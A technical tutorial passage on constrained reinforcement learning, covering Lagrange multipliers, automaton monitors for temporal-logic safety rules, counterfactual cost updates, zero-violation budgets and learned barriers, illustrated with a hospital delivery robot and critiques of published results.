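| Budget with learned multiplier | 751 W | 56% |

The comparison somewhat favours the multiplier, because the fixed weight applied to the size of the motor commands while the budget applied to the power itself. Power is also an easy case for a budget on the average, because a battery drains according to average power. Such a budget may not fully capture a rule that something must never happen.

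The evidence for the automaton version is weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to move among coloured zones under temporal logic rules. Its wall-hit rate was 4.3% or 4.7%, depending on the version, compared with 3.7% for PPO without constraints. These differences are well within the variation between training runs. The multipliers ended at 0.0048 and 0.0018, so the penalty probably had little effect on training. Wall hits are also a poor test of the method, since the monitors' costs came from the zone rules.

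Their convergence theorem does not settle the matter either, because its bound on the cost side includes the largest possible difference between the cost and the budget, which the bounded quantity can never exceed.

Rescaling the reward and the cost can make tuning easier. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot models that take images and language instructions as input, normalises each separately before combining them, so that a change in the scale of one does not distort the other.

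### Rules with deadlines

Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, apply the method to signal temporal logic, which is similar to LTL but handles real-valued signals and explicit time limits. Their simulated two-wheeled robot had to save fuel while obeying one of two rules. Under the first, at every step up to step 900, the robot had to visit two regions within the next 99 steps. Under the second, it had to reach one of the regions within 450 steps and stay there for 49 steps.

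The first rule depends on the last 100 positions, which would give the network 300 inputs. Ikemoto and Ushio reduced the inputs to five by replacing this history with one number per region that records how recently the robot was there, much like a monitor's state. Without this step, the agent could not learn to follow the rule.

Early in training, the agent almost never satisfied the rule, so λ grew until the rule dominated the objective, and learning was slow. With the second rule, the agent never came close to the required level. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore trained the agent on the rule alone for the first 300,000 of 600,000 steps, then added the fuel cost. With this change, it reached the required level under both rules.

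The choice of algorithm also affected compliance. The multiplier update relied on a network's estimate of future compliance, and if that estimate is too optimistic, λ falls while the robot is still breaking the rule. An algorithm that used a single estimate missed the required level of compliance, while two that used the more pessimistic of two estimates reached it.

The required level is much weaker than the rule. In effect, each step of violation costs 1, discounted by 0.99 per step, and the budget is 40. A robot that takes 30 steps to reach both regions for the first time accumulates a cost of 26. It could then break the rule at every step from about step 196 to the end of the 1,000-step episode without exceeding the budget. Ikemoto and Ushio also measured the share of trajectories that satisfied the whole formula, which rose as the agent's compliance improved.

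### A budget of 0.01 and violation rates above 40%

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear failure with DQN agents trained using a Lagrange multiplier, a budget of 0.01 and a step size of 0.01. The agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a hovering drone, and earn more reward for updating the controls less often. The cost is 1 when a one-step prediction shows the system tilting beyond a set angle. This cost needs no automaton because it depends only on the current state and action. The table gives averages over three training runs.

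| System | Predicted violations, final policy | Actual violations, final policy | Actual violations, best saved policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42% | 43% | 8% |
| Cart and pole | 19% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Drone in two dimensions | 66% | 59% | 35% |

The budget applied to predicted violations, so the final policies' actual violations exceeded it by a factor of 19 to 66. The actual violation rate for the cart and pole looks low only because the episode ends as soon as the pole tilts past 12 degrees, the same angle that defines a violation, so each fall counts as a single violating step. Many of those episodes ended early.

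The results varied greatly between runs. For the pendulum, the standard deviation was about 49 percentage points, so some runs probably met the budget while others failed completely. The small step size may have contributed, because each update could raise λ by at most 0.0099. Reaching a multiplier of 10 would have taken more than 1,000 updates, while the bonus for infrequent control was as high as 8 or 16 per step.

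Training with a multiplier does not always fail. In the same study, a Lagrangian agent finished with no violations on a harder, three-dimensional drone task when trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the bonus kept the policy away from the limit, but the result comes from a single training run. Their own method, which overrides an action when it predicts a violation, had no actual violations on the three simpler systems.

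### Language models

Developers also use multipliers to train language models from human feedback. In the standard version, one learned model scores a response's helpfulness and another scores its harmfulness. Training maximises expected helpfulness while keeping expected harmfulness below a threshold d. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this version as a test case.

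Such training usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference model. Like the entropy bonus for the delivery robot, this penalty ensures that each λ has a single best policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this to reduce the problem to a search over λ. For a given λ, the best policy is the reference model with more weight on responses whose helpfulness score minus λ times their harm score is high. Training can still oscillate when the algorithm only partly optimizes the policy between updates to λ, as practical methods do. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with optimistic updates.

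## Learning the cost across the automaton's states

The multiplier sets the penalty for a violation, but the agent still has to learn which earlier actions lead to one. This is hard when the monitor emits a cost only at the moment of violation. If the robot steps in a spill 30 steps before it enters the ward, every step before it enters has a cost of 0, including the step into the spill.

Violations also become rarer as training succeeds. A robot that just meets the hospital's budget of 0.005 completes a batch of 100 deliveries without a violation about 61% of the time, so the batch contains no examples of what to avoid.

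Sparse signals can make an agent overcautious or lead it to ignore its task. Quint and colleagues note that keeping violations rare may require a large penalty relative to the reward, which may lead the agent to settle early on an overcautious policy and explore slowly. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) trained agents on an ordinary reward plus a weighted bonus for completing a temporal logic task. The bonus came so rarely that the learned policies often ignored the task and collected only the ordinary reward.

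### A cost critic on product states

A cost critic is a learned estimate of the cost still to come. For a policy π, it satisfies the recursion

Q_c(s, u, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ c + γ Σ π(a′ | s′, u′) Q_c(s′, u′, a′) ]

where the first sum is over next states s′, the second is over next actions a′, and u′ is the monitor's next state. If the monitor emits a single cost of 1 on entering "violated" and there is no discounting, Q_c is the probability that the robot will still break the rule.

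The critic needs u as an input even if the policy already has it. Suppose the robot reaches the ward door with dry wheels 80% of the time and with wet wheels 20% of the time. A critic that receives only the robot's position learns a cost of 0.2 for entering. The policy is then trained on the same cost estimate in both cases, which gives it no incentive to visit the mat only when the wheels are wet. With u as an input, the critic can learn the correct costs, 0 for dry wheels and 1 for wet wheels.

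Quint and colleagues encode the current automaton state as a one-hot vector and give the network a learned low-dimensional embedding of it. They note that if the translation function has its own memory, the agent needs that information too. Another design gives the network a separate set of outputs for each automaton state, so a single pass produces the values for all of them, which is convenient for the method described next.

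### Counterfactual updates

The designer wrote the monitor, so its transition function is known. After one real step, software can work out what the monitor would have done from each of its states, and the critic can learn from every case. Such an update is counterfactual because it uses monitor states the agent was not in. The algorithm for a cost critic has four steps:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′. The labelling function gives the labels σ = L(s, a, s′).
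2. For every monitor state ū, the software computes the next state ū′ = δ(ū, σ) and the cost c̄ that the monitor would have emitted.
3. It computes a target for each ū. The target is c̄ if the episode would have ended there, and c̄ + γQ_c(s′, ū′, a′) otherwise, where a′ is an action that the policy would choose in (s′, ū′).
4. It moves each estimate Q_c(s, ū, a) part of the way towards its target.

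Suppose a robot with dry wheels enters the ward, on a map where it can steer at every step. The step into the ward gives three updates, one for each state of the ward monitor.

| Assumed monitor state | Next monitor state | Cost | Target for "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry (the real one) | dry | 0 | estimated later cost from "dry" |
| wet | violated | 1 | 1 |
| violated | violated | 0 | 0 |

The second row is useful because it lets the critic learn the cost of entering with wet wheels from a robot that entered with dry ones. The critic keeps learning this on every delivery, even after the policy has stopped breaking the rule.

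Counterfactual updates can save many trips. Suppose the robot always follows the same cells on the short route, the spill is 30 steps before the ward, and each update replaces the old estimate entirely. Without counterfactual updates, the cost moves back one step on each trip with wet wheels, so it reaches the spill after 31 such trips, or about 155 trips in total if there is a spill on one trip in five. With counterfactual updates, the cost moves back on every trip and reaches the spill after about 35. Replaying stored trips narrows this gap.

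The idea comes from work on reward machines. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed a version that learns a separate value function for each machine state. Their later version learns one function across all states and feeds the extra experiences to a standard algorithm, which takes two additional lines of code in tabular Q-learning. The two versions are identical when values are stored in tables, and the later one did slightly better with neural networks. In their motivating example, an agent wanders into the office before it has any coffee. With ordinary learning, the agent learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee, but with the counterfactual update it also learns the way to the office for when it has some.

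Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) extended the method to automata for infinite traces in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. Both groups worked with rewards, but the same updates work for the monitor's cost. It is best to store the cost separately from the reward, since a critic for r − λc goes out of date whenever λ changes.

Each step produces one update for every combination of monitor states, so a designer with ten separate monitors would have to sample from these updates.

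### When the updates are valid

The method relies on the environment's transitions not depending on the monitor's state. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states this condition for reward machines, where an action taken in s leads to the same distribution of next states whatever state the machine is in. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to prove that tabular Q-learning with counterfactual updates converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. For a fixed λ, the proof also covers the reward r − λc.

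Wet wheels might violate the condition. If they slip, the robot's next position depends on whether they are wet, and relabelling a dry step as wet would teach the robot that wet wheels grip. The designer can add wetness to the environment state s, but the robot can then no longer learn about wet trips from dry ones.

Ending the episode at a violation also makes the environment depend on the monitor. Suppose the simulator stops when a wet robot enters the ward, and the robot normally earns its reward of 10 a few steps past the door. If the software copies the "episode over" signal into the update for "dry", the reward critic learns that dry robots also earn nothing after entering. The algorithm of Toro Icarte and colleagues avoids this by checking, for each assumed monitor state, whether the monitor would have ended the episode. The simulator also has to return the state the robot actually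 reached, not the first state of the next episode.

On-policy gradient methods such as PPO are harder to use with relabelled data because they assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions in the recorded states. Suppose the policy enters the ward with probability 0.99 when dry and 0.02 when wet. Relabelling dry entries as wet makes entering while wet look common, when the policy rarely does it. Weighting each action by the ratio of the two probabilities corrects this on average, but the rare dry robot that turned away from the door would get a weight of 0.98/0.01 = 98, and such large weights make learning very noisy. Value learning avoids the problem because the critic estimates the cost of an action already taken, whoever chose it, and takes the next action from the policy at the relabelled state.

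Policy gradient methods also need the total reward over the rest of the episode, so relabelling single steps is not enough. Voloshin and colleagues relabel whole trajectories. They start the automaton in a different state and rerun it over the same labels, which determines all its later states. The actions are still those the policy chose for the real automaton states, so the mismatch remains. Even so, in tests on seven combinations of environment, task and algorithm, with ten training runs each, the method clearly improved learning in every environment except a driving simulator. The improvements included two tasks trained with PPO.

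### A cost that rises before the violation

Quint and colleagues make the cost itself less sparse. They add a term that depends on how close the automaton is to a violation:

c′ = G(q′) + β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q))

where q and q′ are the automaton's states before and after the step, G is the original cost, and β sets the strength of the new term. The potential Φ is

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/T₀)

where T(q) is the average number of steps from q to the next violation under the current policy, and T₀ is a baseline. The potential is 1 at a violation, 1/2 when a violation is T₀ steps away on average, and close to 0 when it is much further off. They estimate T(q) from recorded episodes and update it only between episodes. For T₀ they divide the episode length by the budget, which gives 40 steps for a 1,000-step episode and a budget of 25.

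Suppose the ward monitor has T₀ = 40, and a violation is on average 200 steps away from "dry" and 10 from "wet". The potentials are then 0.03 for "dry", 0.84 for "wet" and 1 for "violated". With β = γ = 1, the costs are as follows.

| Trace | Original costs | Dense costs | Dense total |
|---|---|---|---|
| spill, mat, ward | 0, 0, 0 | 0.81, −0.81, 0 | 0 |
| mat, spill, ward | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.81, 1.16 | 1.97 |

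The robot now incurs a cost as soon as it drives through the spill, and gets it back at the mat.

The potential must be 0 at the end of every episode so that no added cost is left over. Otherwise, a robot that steps in a spill and goes straight back to its charger ends the episode with a cost of 0.81, even though it has obeyed the rule. When the potential ends at 0, the added terms sum to −0.03 on every trace, so they cannot change which policy is best. This constant still matters when the budget is small (the hospital's is 0.005), so the multiplier update should use the original cost.

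The recipe for T₀ also works poorly with small budgets. For a 1,200-step delivery and a budget of 0.005, T₀ is 240,000 steps. Early in training, when a robot on the short route breaks the rule about once every 6,000 steps, the potential of "dry" is already 0.98, so a spill hardly changes the cost. Quint and colleagues found their method insensitive to the exact baseline, but they tested it on tasks where violations were much more frequent.

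### Safety Gym and Atari

Quint and colleagues tested the extra input in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The 12 settings covered two robots, three tasks for each, and two levels of difficulty. All agents trained with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, with a budget of 25, and half also received the automaton's state. The table gives results for four settings as fractions of those for PPO without constraints. The agent that received the automaton's state comes first in each pair.

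| Setting | Return | Violations at the end | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, push a box, harder | 0.938 / 0.670 | 0.173 / 0.295 | 0.148 / 0.258 |
| Car, reach a goal, easier | 0.825 / 0.803 | 0.295 / 0.475 | 0.284 / 0.445 |
| Car, push a box, easier | 0.737 / 0.882 | 0.032 / 0.387 | 0.069 / 0.420 |
| Car, press buttons, harder | 0.031 / 0.009 | 0.147 / 0.009 | 0.076 / 0.078 |

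They report that the agent with the automaton state strictly dominated the other in 6 of the 12 settings, meaning it was at least as good on both return and cost and better on at least one. That count holds for cost over all of training, but it is 4 for violations at the end of training. Two of the six are button tasks in which neither agent earned more than about 3% of the unconstrained return, so the comparison means little there. The automaton state lowered the cost over training in 11 of the 12 settings, which is the clearest result.

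However, the rule in these tests was to avoid touching a hazard, and following it does not depend on history. The automaton's input was the distance to the nearest hazard, sorted into ten levels, and the agent's sensors already provided that distance. The improvement therefore comes from a convenient summary of current information, and the tests do not show how much an agent gains from remembering past events. The dense cost helped only when the penalty was small, and both return and cost were high in that case.

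Some of the Atari rules do depend on history. The "no repeats" rule prohibits four moves in a row in the same direction. Here Quint and colleagues trained DQN agents with the automaton state and a fixed penalty, and compared them with plain DQN. The table gives violations per 100 steps.

| Game | Rule | Plain DQN | With automaton state and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | no repeats | 13.59 | 0.45 |
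| Breakout | no dithering | 0.12 | 0.0008 |
| Breakout | keep the paddle near the ball | 13.40 | 6.15 |
| Seaquest | no repeats | 9.74 | 2.71 |
| Seaquest | no dithering | 1.61 | 0.081 |
| Space Invaders | no repeats | 10.88 | 5.39 |
| Space Invaders | dodge nearby shots | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | no dithering | 0.53 | 0 |

Scores changed little in Space Invaders and fell by 17% and 29% in Seaquest, where they also varied widely between runs. The reductions in violations are large, but plain DQN had neither the penalty nor the automaton state, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The researchers picked the settings with the fewest violations for each rule, which makes the results look better. The dense cost was among the chosen settings for three of the eight rules, including the one that no agent broke.

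In a simulated running task, a moderate penalty for breaking a rule against dithering raised the return from 1,555 to 2,524 and cut violations from 83 to 62 per episode. The largest penalty cut violations to 17 per episode, but the return fell to 639.

### Learning the worst moment instead of the total

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, the method of Manganaris and colleagues, replaces the sum of costs with a minimum. It compiles a temporal logic formula that describes both the task and its safety conditions into an automaton. For every automaton state from which success is still possible, the safety condition is to avoid the labels that lead directly to a state from which success is impossible. In the ward monitor, the state "wet" has the condition "not ward" and the state "dry" has none.

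At each step the agent receives a safety margin m, which is positive if the current condition holds and negative if it does not. The critic estimates the smallest margin from now on, with the target

y = γ_c min(m, Q_c(s′, u′, a′)) + (1 − γ_c) m

The agent then picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose Q_c is above 0. If no action qualifies, it picks the safest one. The method needs no multiplier.

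The discount γ_c determines how early the critic warns of a violation. Suppose the margin is 0.5, then 0.3, then −0.2 at a violation, and positive afterwards. With γ_c = 0.8, the critic's values at these three steps are 0.02, −0.10 and −0.20, so the first step still counts as safe. With γ_c = 0.98, they are −0.18, −0.19 and −0.20. The researchers therefore raise γ_c from 0.80 to 0.98 during training. Their convergence proof requires γ_c to approach 1. At 0.98, if the margin stays at 0.5 until the violation, the critic still gives no warning 17 or more steps ahead.

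The constraint applies to the *expected* minimum, so in a random environment a policy can satisfy it and still break the rule in some episodes. If the margin is 1 when the delivery robot obeys the rule and −1 when it breaks it, and the short route breaks it in one episode out of five, that route has an expected minimum of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is above 0, so the robot would take the short route every time. With these margins, limiting the violation probability to d requires a threshold of 1 − 2d, which is 0.9 when d is 0.05.

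Manganaris and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point mass, quadcopter and four-legged robot, with five tasks each. They trained five policies per combination for 5 million steps and ran each policy for 16 episodes. One baseline used counterfactual updates with shaped rewards and ended the episode at a violation. The other, the Logical Options Framework, learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 for every unsafe step. The table gives success rates on the three tasks with a forbidden region, in the order point mass, quadcopter, four-legged robot.

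| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical options | Counterfactual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach a goal, always avoid the region | 100%, 95%, 85% | 0%, 15%, 9% | 4%, 3%, 4% |
| avoid the region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60%, 98%, 88% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 0%, 0% |
| loop between two goals, always avoid the region | 63%, 83%, 78% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Success required both reaching the goals and staying safe, so a robot that never moved counted as a failure, just like one that entered the forbidden region. Much of the new method's advantage comes from reaching the goals. It also learns from failed attempts by treating the place the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Without this, its average success rate over all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. The counterfactual baseline did not learn from failed attempts in this way, and it succeeded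 in at most 61% of episodes even on the tasks without a forbidden region. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how well counterfactual updates work for learning a cost.

A second comparison, more relevant to constrained MDPs, used a discounted sum of costs instead of the minimum and allowed only actions whose predicted sum was below a limit. With the best of four limits, success on the safety tasks was 4.6%, compared with 75.4% for the minimum. This is strong evidence against limiting a predicted sum at every action, but the comparison did not test a multiplier or a monitor that emits its cost only once. With such a monitor and no discounting, the sum would have a fixed range, like the minimum.

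Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points inside a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated episodes and then ran on the real arm. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and they leave larger differences between simulation and reality to future work.

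## Setting the budget to zero

A budget of zero exactly expresses a rule that something must never happen. Costs cannot be negative, so the expected total cost is zero only if the total is zero with probability one, and the limit on the average becomes an almost-sure constraint. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) point out this equivalence in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* for a damage signal that is 1 at an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. The equivalence holds with or without discounting, and for both absorbing and resetting monitors.

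The difficulty is in training, because the theory behind the multiplier relies on Slater's condition.

### Slack and the size of the multiplier

Slater's condition requires a policy π̄ and a number ξ > 0, the slack, with J_c(π̄) ≤ d − ξ. If d = 0, π̄ would need a negative expected cost, so the condition fails for every "never" rule in every environment. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still assume it in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* and call it mild in practice, and Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) also assume it in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*. The condition is mild for a limit on power consumption, since a vehicle can nearly always use a little less power.

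Slack also determines the upper limit on the best multiplier λ* from the previous section on multipliers. If R* is the best reward within the budget, then

λ* ≤ (R* − J_r(π̄))/ξ

Most papers replace the numerator with the full range of possible rewards. Zhou and colleagues get a bound of 1/ξ when the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Algorithms use such bounds to cap λ. Pandit and colleagues cap their weight on the cost at 2/ξ, and *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses 4/ξ. The slack ξ cannot exceed the budget, so for the hospital's budget of 0.005 these caps are at least 400 and 800.

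For the delivery robot, suppose the hospital knows only that the reward lies between 6 and 10 and that the long route has no cost. The slack is then d.

| Budget d | Bound on the multiplier, 4/d | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 800 | 20 |
| 0.0005 | 8,000 | 20 |
| 0 | none | 20 or anything above |

The bound on the optimal multiplier diverges, but the multiplier itself does not change. Without Slater's condition, a finite optimal multiplier is therefore no longer guaranteed, and whether one exists depends on the problem.

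Small slack also increases the number of samples needed for a guarantee. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, prove that a number of samples growing as 1/ξ², where ξ is the slack, is enough to meet every constraint strictly. Reducing the slack from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies this number by 100.

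### A finite multiplier that can only rise

In a finite MDP, the problem is a linear program, and duality for linear programs needs no slack. It is enough that some policy meets the budget and that the reward is bounded. With d = 0, the delivery robot's dual function is

D(λ) = max(10 − 0.2λ, 6)

The dual function's minimum is 6, the reward of the long route, and it is reached at every λ of 20 or more. At exactly 20 the two routes tie, so λ must exceed 20 for the long route to be the only optimal one. In general, the critical value is the largest ratio of extra reward to added risk among the deterministic policies. If the short route's risk were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the critical value would be 4,000.

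With a budget of zero, λ can never fall. If λ starts at 0, its value after T rounds is the step size times the sum of the average costs from all T rounds. This sum includes every violation in training, even those the robot committed before it had learned anything.

Suppose an untrained robot breaks the rule in 90% of its episodes for the first 50 rounds, and the step size is 22. λ then reaches 990 and never drops below that. With exact cost estimates this does no harm, because the long route is the best choice for every λ above 20. But if the cost critic wrongly assigns the long route a cost of 0.01, the resulting penalty is 9.9. This exceeds the 6 the robot earns on that route, so it may learn to stay at its charger. An upper limit on λ helps only if the designer has some idea of the critical value. Starting with a positive budget and lowering it to zero in stages is probably safer, because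 λ can still fall in the early rounds.

A zero budget removes one weakness of the usual guarantees. Pandit and colleagues note that an agent can alternate between slightly over and slightly under its budget, which keeps the signed sum of its violations near zero even though it is over budget half the time. With a budget of zero, no round can be under budget to offset the violations.

### When no multiplier is large enough

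With continuous choices, a finite multiplier may not exist. Suppose the robot chooses how far to exceed a safe speed. Its extra reward equals the extra speed, and the risk of a violation equals the square of the extra speed. A risk of x then gives an extra reward of √x. Under a budget of zero, the right choice is x = 0.

For a fixed λ, the robot maximises √x − λx. The derivative, 1/(2√x) − λ, is zero at

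x = 1/(4λ²)

so every finite λ leaves some risk. A multiplier of 10 leaves 0.0025 and a multiplier of 100 leaves 0.000025. The dual function is D(λ) = 1/(4λ), which approaches the correct value of 0 but never reaches it. The duality gap is zero, and yet no multiplier is best.

The multiplier λ is the slope of the curve of reward against budget d. Here the curve is √d, so its slope is 1/(2√d), which is 5 at d = 0.01, 50 at d = 0.0001 and infinite at zero. If the risk grew in proportion to the extra speed, the slope at zero would be finite, and a large enough λ would remove the risk. The rule is the same in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from the rule alone whether a finite multiplier can enforce it.

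Training progresses slowly in the bad case. With a step size of 1 and exact cost estimates, λ grows roughly as the cube root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, λ is about 20 and the risk is about 0.00065. Reducing the risk by another factor of 100 takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

Neural network policies usually use a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so no action ever has probability zero. For the delivery robot with the entropy bonus from the section on multipliers (τ = 1, step size 22), λ never stops rising when the budget is zero. It reaches about 54 after 1,000 rounds and 65 after 10,000, when the robot still breaks the rule about once in 44,000 episodes.

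A Gaussian policy, the common choice for continuous actions such as steering, has the same property. If the edge of a forbidden area is four standard deviations from the intended course, the chance of crossing it is about 0.00003 per step. Over 1,200 independent steps, the chance of at least one crossing is almost 4%. Running the policy without its random noise after training avoids this, but violations during training still increase λ.

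### Why a tighter budget does not help

Designers who want to be sure of meeting a positive budget usually train with a slightly smaller one. Bai and colleagues analyse this method. Stated in terms of costs, they train with a budget of d − κ, where κ is at most half the slack, and show that the final policy has an expected cost of at most d. They call this "zero constraint violation". By this definition, a robot with d = 0.05 that breaks the rule in 5% of its episodes has zero constraint violation.

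The loss of reward is small because the agent can mix the best policy with the slack policy π̄. If it uses π̄ in a fraction κ/ξ of its episodes, its expected cost falls by at least κ. For the delivery robot with d = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, the fraction is 0.2, so the robot takes the long route instead of following the best policy in one episode out of five, and its reward falls from 7 to 6.8. In a simulated queue with two constraints, Bai and colleagues found that the tightened version kept both constraint values within their limits with a similar reward.

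With d = 0, the tightened budget would be −κ, which no policy can meet. A hospital can set a budget of 0.005 and train with 0.004, but then it no longer requires that violations never happen.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

Sometimes the agent has to learn from recorded data, without trying anything itself. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove a limit on what is then possible without Slater's condition. For any learning algorithm there is a constrained MDP, with a single constraint, on which the expected violation after N samples is at least of the order of

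√(SC/((1 − γ)³N))

up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ). S is the number of states, and C measures how badly the data cover the places that the best policy visits. Four times as much data can at best halve the violation on such a problem.

The proof uses a problem where each of many states offers two actions. The right action leads to a good outcome, worth +1, or a bad one, worth −1, with equal probability. The wrong action leads to the bad outcome slightly more often. The constraint requires the expected total to be at least zero, so only the policy that takes the right action in every state meets it. If the two actions' outcome probabilities differ by about 1/√N, N samples are not enough to tell which action is right.

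This argument does not carry over directly to a "never" rule. In Chen and colleagues' problem, even the right action often leads to a bad outcome, so one bad outcome does not show that an action is wrong. But when the cost is 0 or 1 and the budget is zero, a single violation proves that an action is unsafe. Suppose an action breaks the rule with probability p and the learner discards it at the first violation. After N tries, the expected remaining risk is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most about 0.37/N whatever p is. For 1,000 tries that is less than 0.0004, whereas the error in estimating a risk from 1,000 tries is on the order of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03.

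### Barriers learned from a damage signal

Castellano and colleagues build their method on this difference. They keep a value B(s, a) for every state and action, which is 0 while the action is presumed safe and −∞ once it is known to be unsafe. All values start at 0. After a step from s to s′ with damage signal D, the update is

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

The logarithm is 0 without damage and −∞ with it. An action therefore becomes unsafe if it causes damage, or if it can lead to a state where every action is already unsafe. The agent chooses only among safe actions, those with B = 0, and learns their rewards by ordinary Q-learning. The method uses no multiplier and gives unsafe actions a probability of exactly zero.

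For the ward rule, s would be a product state. On a map where the robot can steer, the first wet entry marks "enter" as unsafe when the wheels are wet. Moving up to the door stays safe because the robot can still turn back to the mat. If the corridor is too narrow to turn in, the mark spreads back to the last place where the robot had a choice.

An action that causes damage with probability p takes 1/p tries on average to detect, so the delivery robot would need five trips on the short route. For a whole MDP, Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of samples by

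(L + 1)(|S||A|/ρ) log(|S||A| + 1)

where L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage, and ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With 1,000 product states, five actions, a delay of 30 steps and ρ = 0.2, the bound is 6.6 million samples. They describe it as loose. In the √x example the risks can be arbitrarily small, so there is no ρ and no bound.

They tested the method on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle, with 28,224 state-action pairs. After learning the barrier, the robot reached its goal in all 100 test runs. An ordinary Q-learning agent with a fixed penalty for collisions reached it in 49 of 100 runs after 50,000 episodes. The comparison favors the barrier, which took two million episodes to learn before the task began. The robot with the barrier also stayed further from the obstacle than necessary, probably because one collision anywhere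 in a grid cell marks the whole cell as unsafe.

The barrier has two limits in the hospital. First, the agent has to break the rule to learn it, and according to the paper such violations are unavoidable without a model of the environment, so the agent should learn in a simulator. Second, an unsafe mark is permanent even when it comes from a false alarm. The spill detector from the section on monitors produces a false violation on about 39% of trips along the long route, so the robot would lose that route after two or three trips.

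For one-step problems, Castellano and colleagues offer a version that tolerates some damage. It discards an action only when a statistical test indicates that the action's damage rate exceeds a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the test wrongly discards an action with a damage rate of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Detecting an action just above the limit then takes up to about 146 tries on average, compared with about ten for the rule that discards an action at the first sign of damage. A limit above the detector's false alarm rate would keep the long route available, but it would also allow real violations that are as rare as the false alarms.

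### Keeping track of the remaining budget

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies rules that tolerate a few violations but require the total damage in an episode to be at most Δ with probability one. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this well. In the paper's example, moving left earns 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, and moving right ends the episode. The best policy moves left Δ times and then right, so it has to know how often it has already moved left. A policy without this memory can be sure of staying within Δ only by moving right at once, which earns nothing.

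An ordinary constraint on expected damage gives a very different result. With a limit of 5, the best policy without memory moves left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is exactly 5, but a third of its episodes exceed 5.

The remedy is to add the remaining budget k to the state, as in Wachi and colleagues' conversion. Castellano and colleagues then calculate the smallest budget that makes an action safe:

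k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ 1 if damage is possible, otherwise 0, + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

The calculation starts with k* = 0 everywhere and repeats until the values stop changing. The agent may take action a with remaining budget k only if k*(s, a) ≤ k. The formula depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so the agent needs only enough data to see each one once. For the map with 1,000 states and five actions, about 104 samples of each action in each state are enough to be 99% sure of seeing every possible transition, if none has a probability below 0.2.

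This also helps with the pacifist merchant, whose unavoidable violations varied from map to map. If the episode ends only at the market, so the merchant cannot simply stay at home, the lowest k* among its actions at the start is the number of dangerous areas it cannot avoid. The designer can use that number as the budget for each map.

Sauté RL, a deep reinforcement learning method from 2022, adds the remaining budget to the network's input in the same way. Once the remaining budget is negative, the method replaces the reward at every step with a fixed penalty. The result is an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms can solve without a multiplier.

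With a budget of zero, the remaining budget only records whether the robot has broken the rule, which an absorbing monitor does anyway. Sauté RL then reduces to a fixed penalty, with the weakness described above. If the total penalty for a violation is 100, a robot that earns √x for taking a risk of x will still choose a risk of 0.000025. The penalty also accrues per step, so a robot that breaks the rule at the ward door, just before the episode ends, incurs very little of it.

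### Blocking actions by monitor lookahead

If the budget is zero, Quint and colleagues prevent violations directly. Before the agent takes its chosen action, the software works out which state the monitor would move to. If that is a violation state, the software checks the agent's next best actions in turn until it finds one that is allowed.

If the last three moves were left, right, left, moving right would put the no-dithering rule's monitor in its violation state, so an agent that prefers to move right moves left instead. Some move is always allowed, because the three previous moves can rule out only one direction.

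The method needs the label before the agent takes the step. For the no-dithering rule, the label is the agent's own move, but for the ward rule, the software has to predict whether the next move will take the robot over the threshold.

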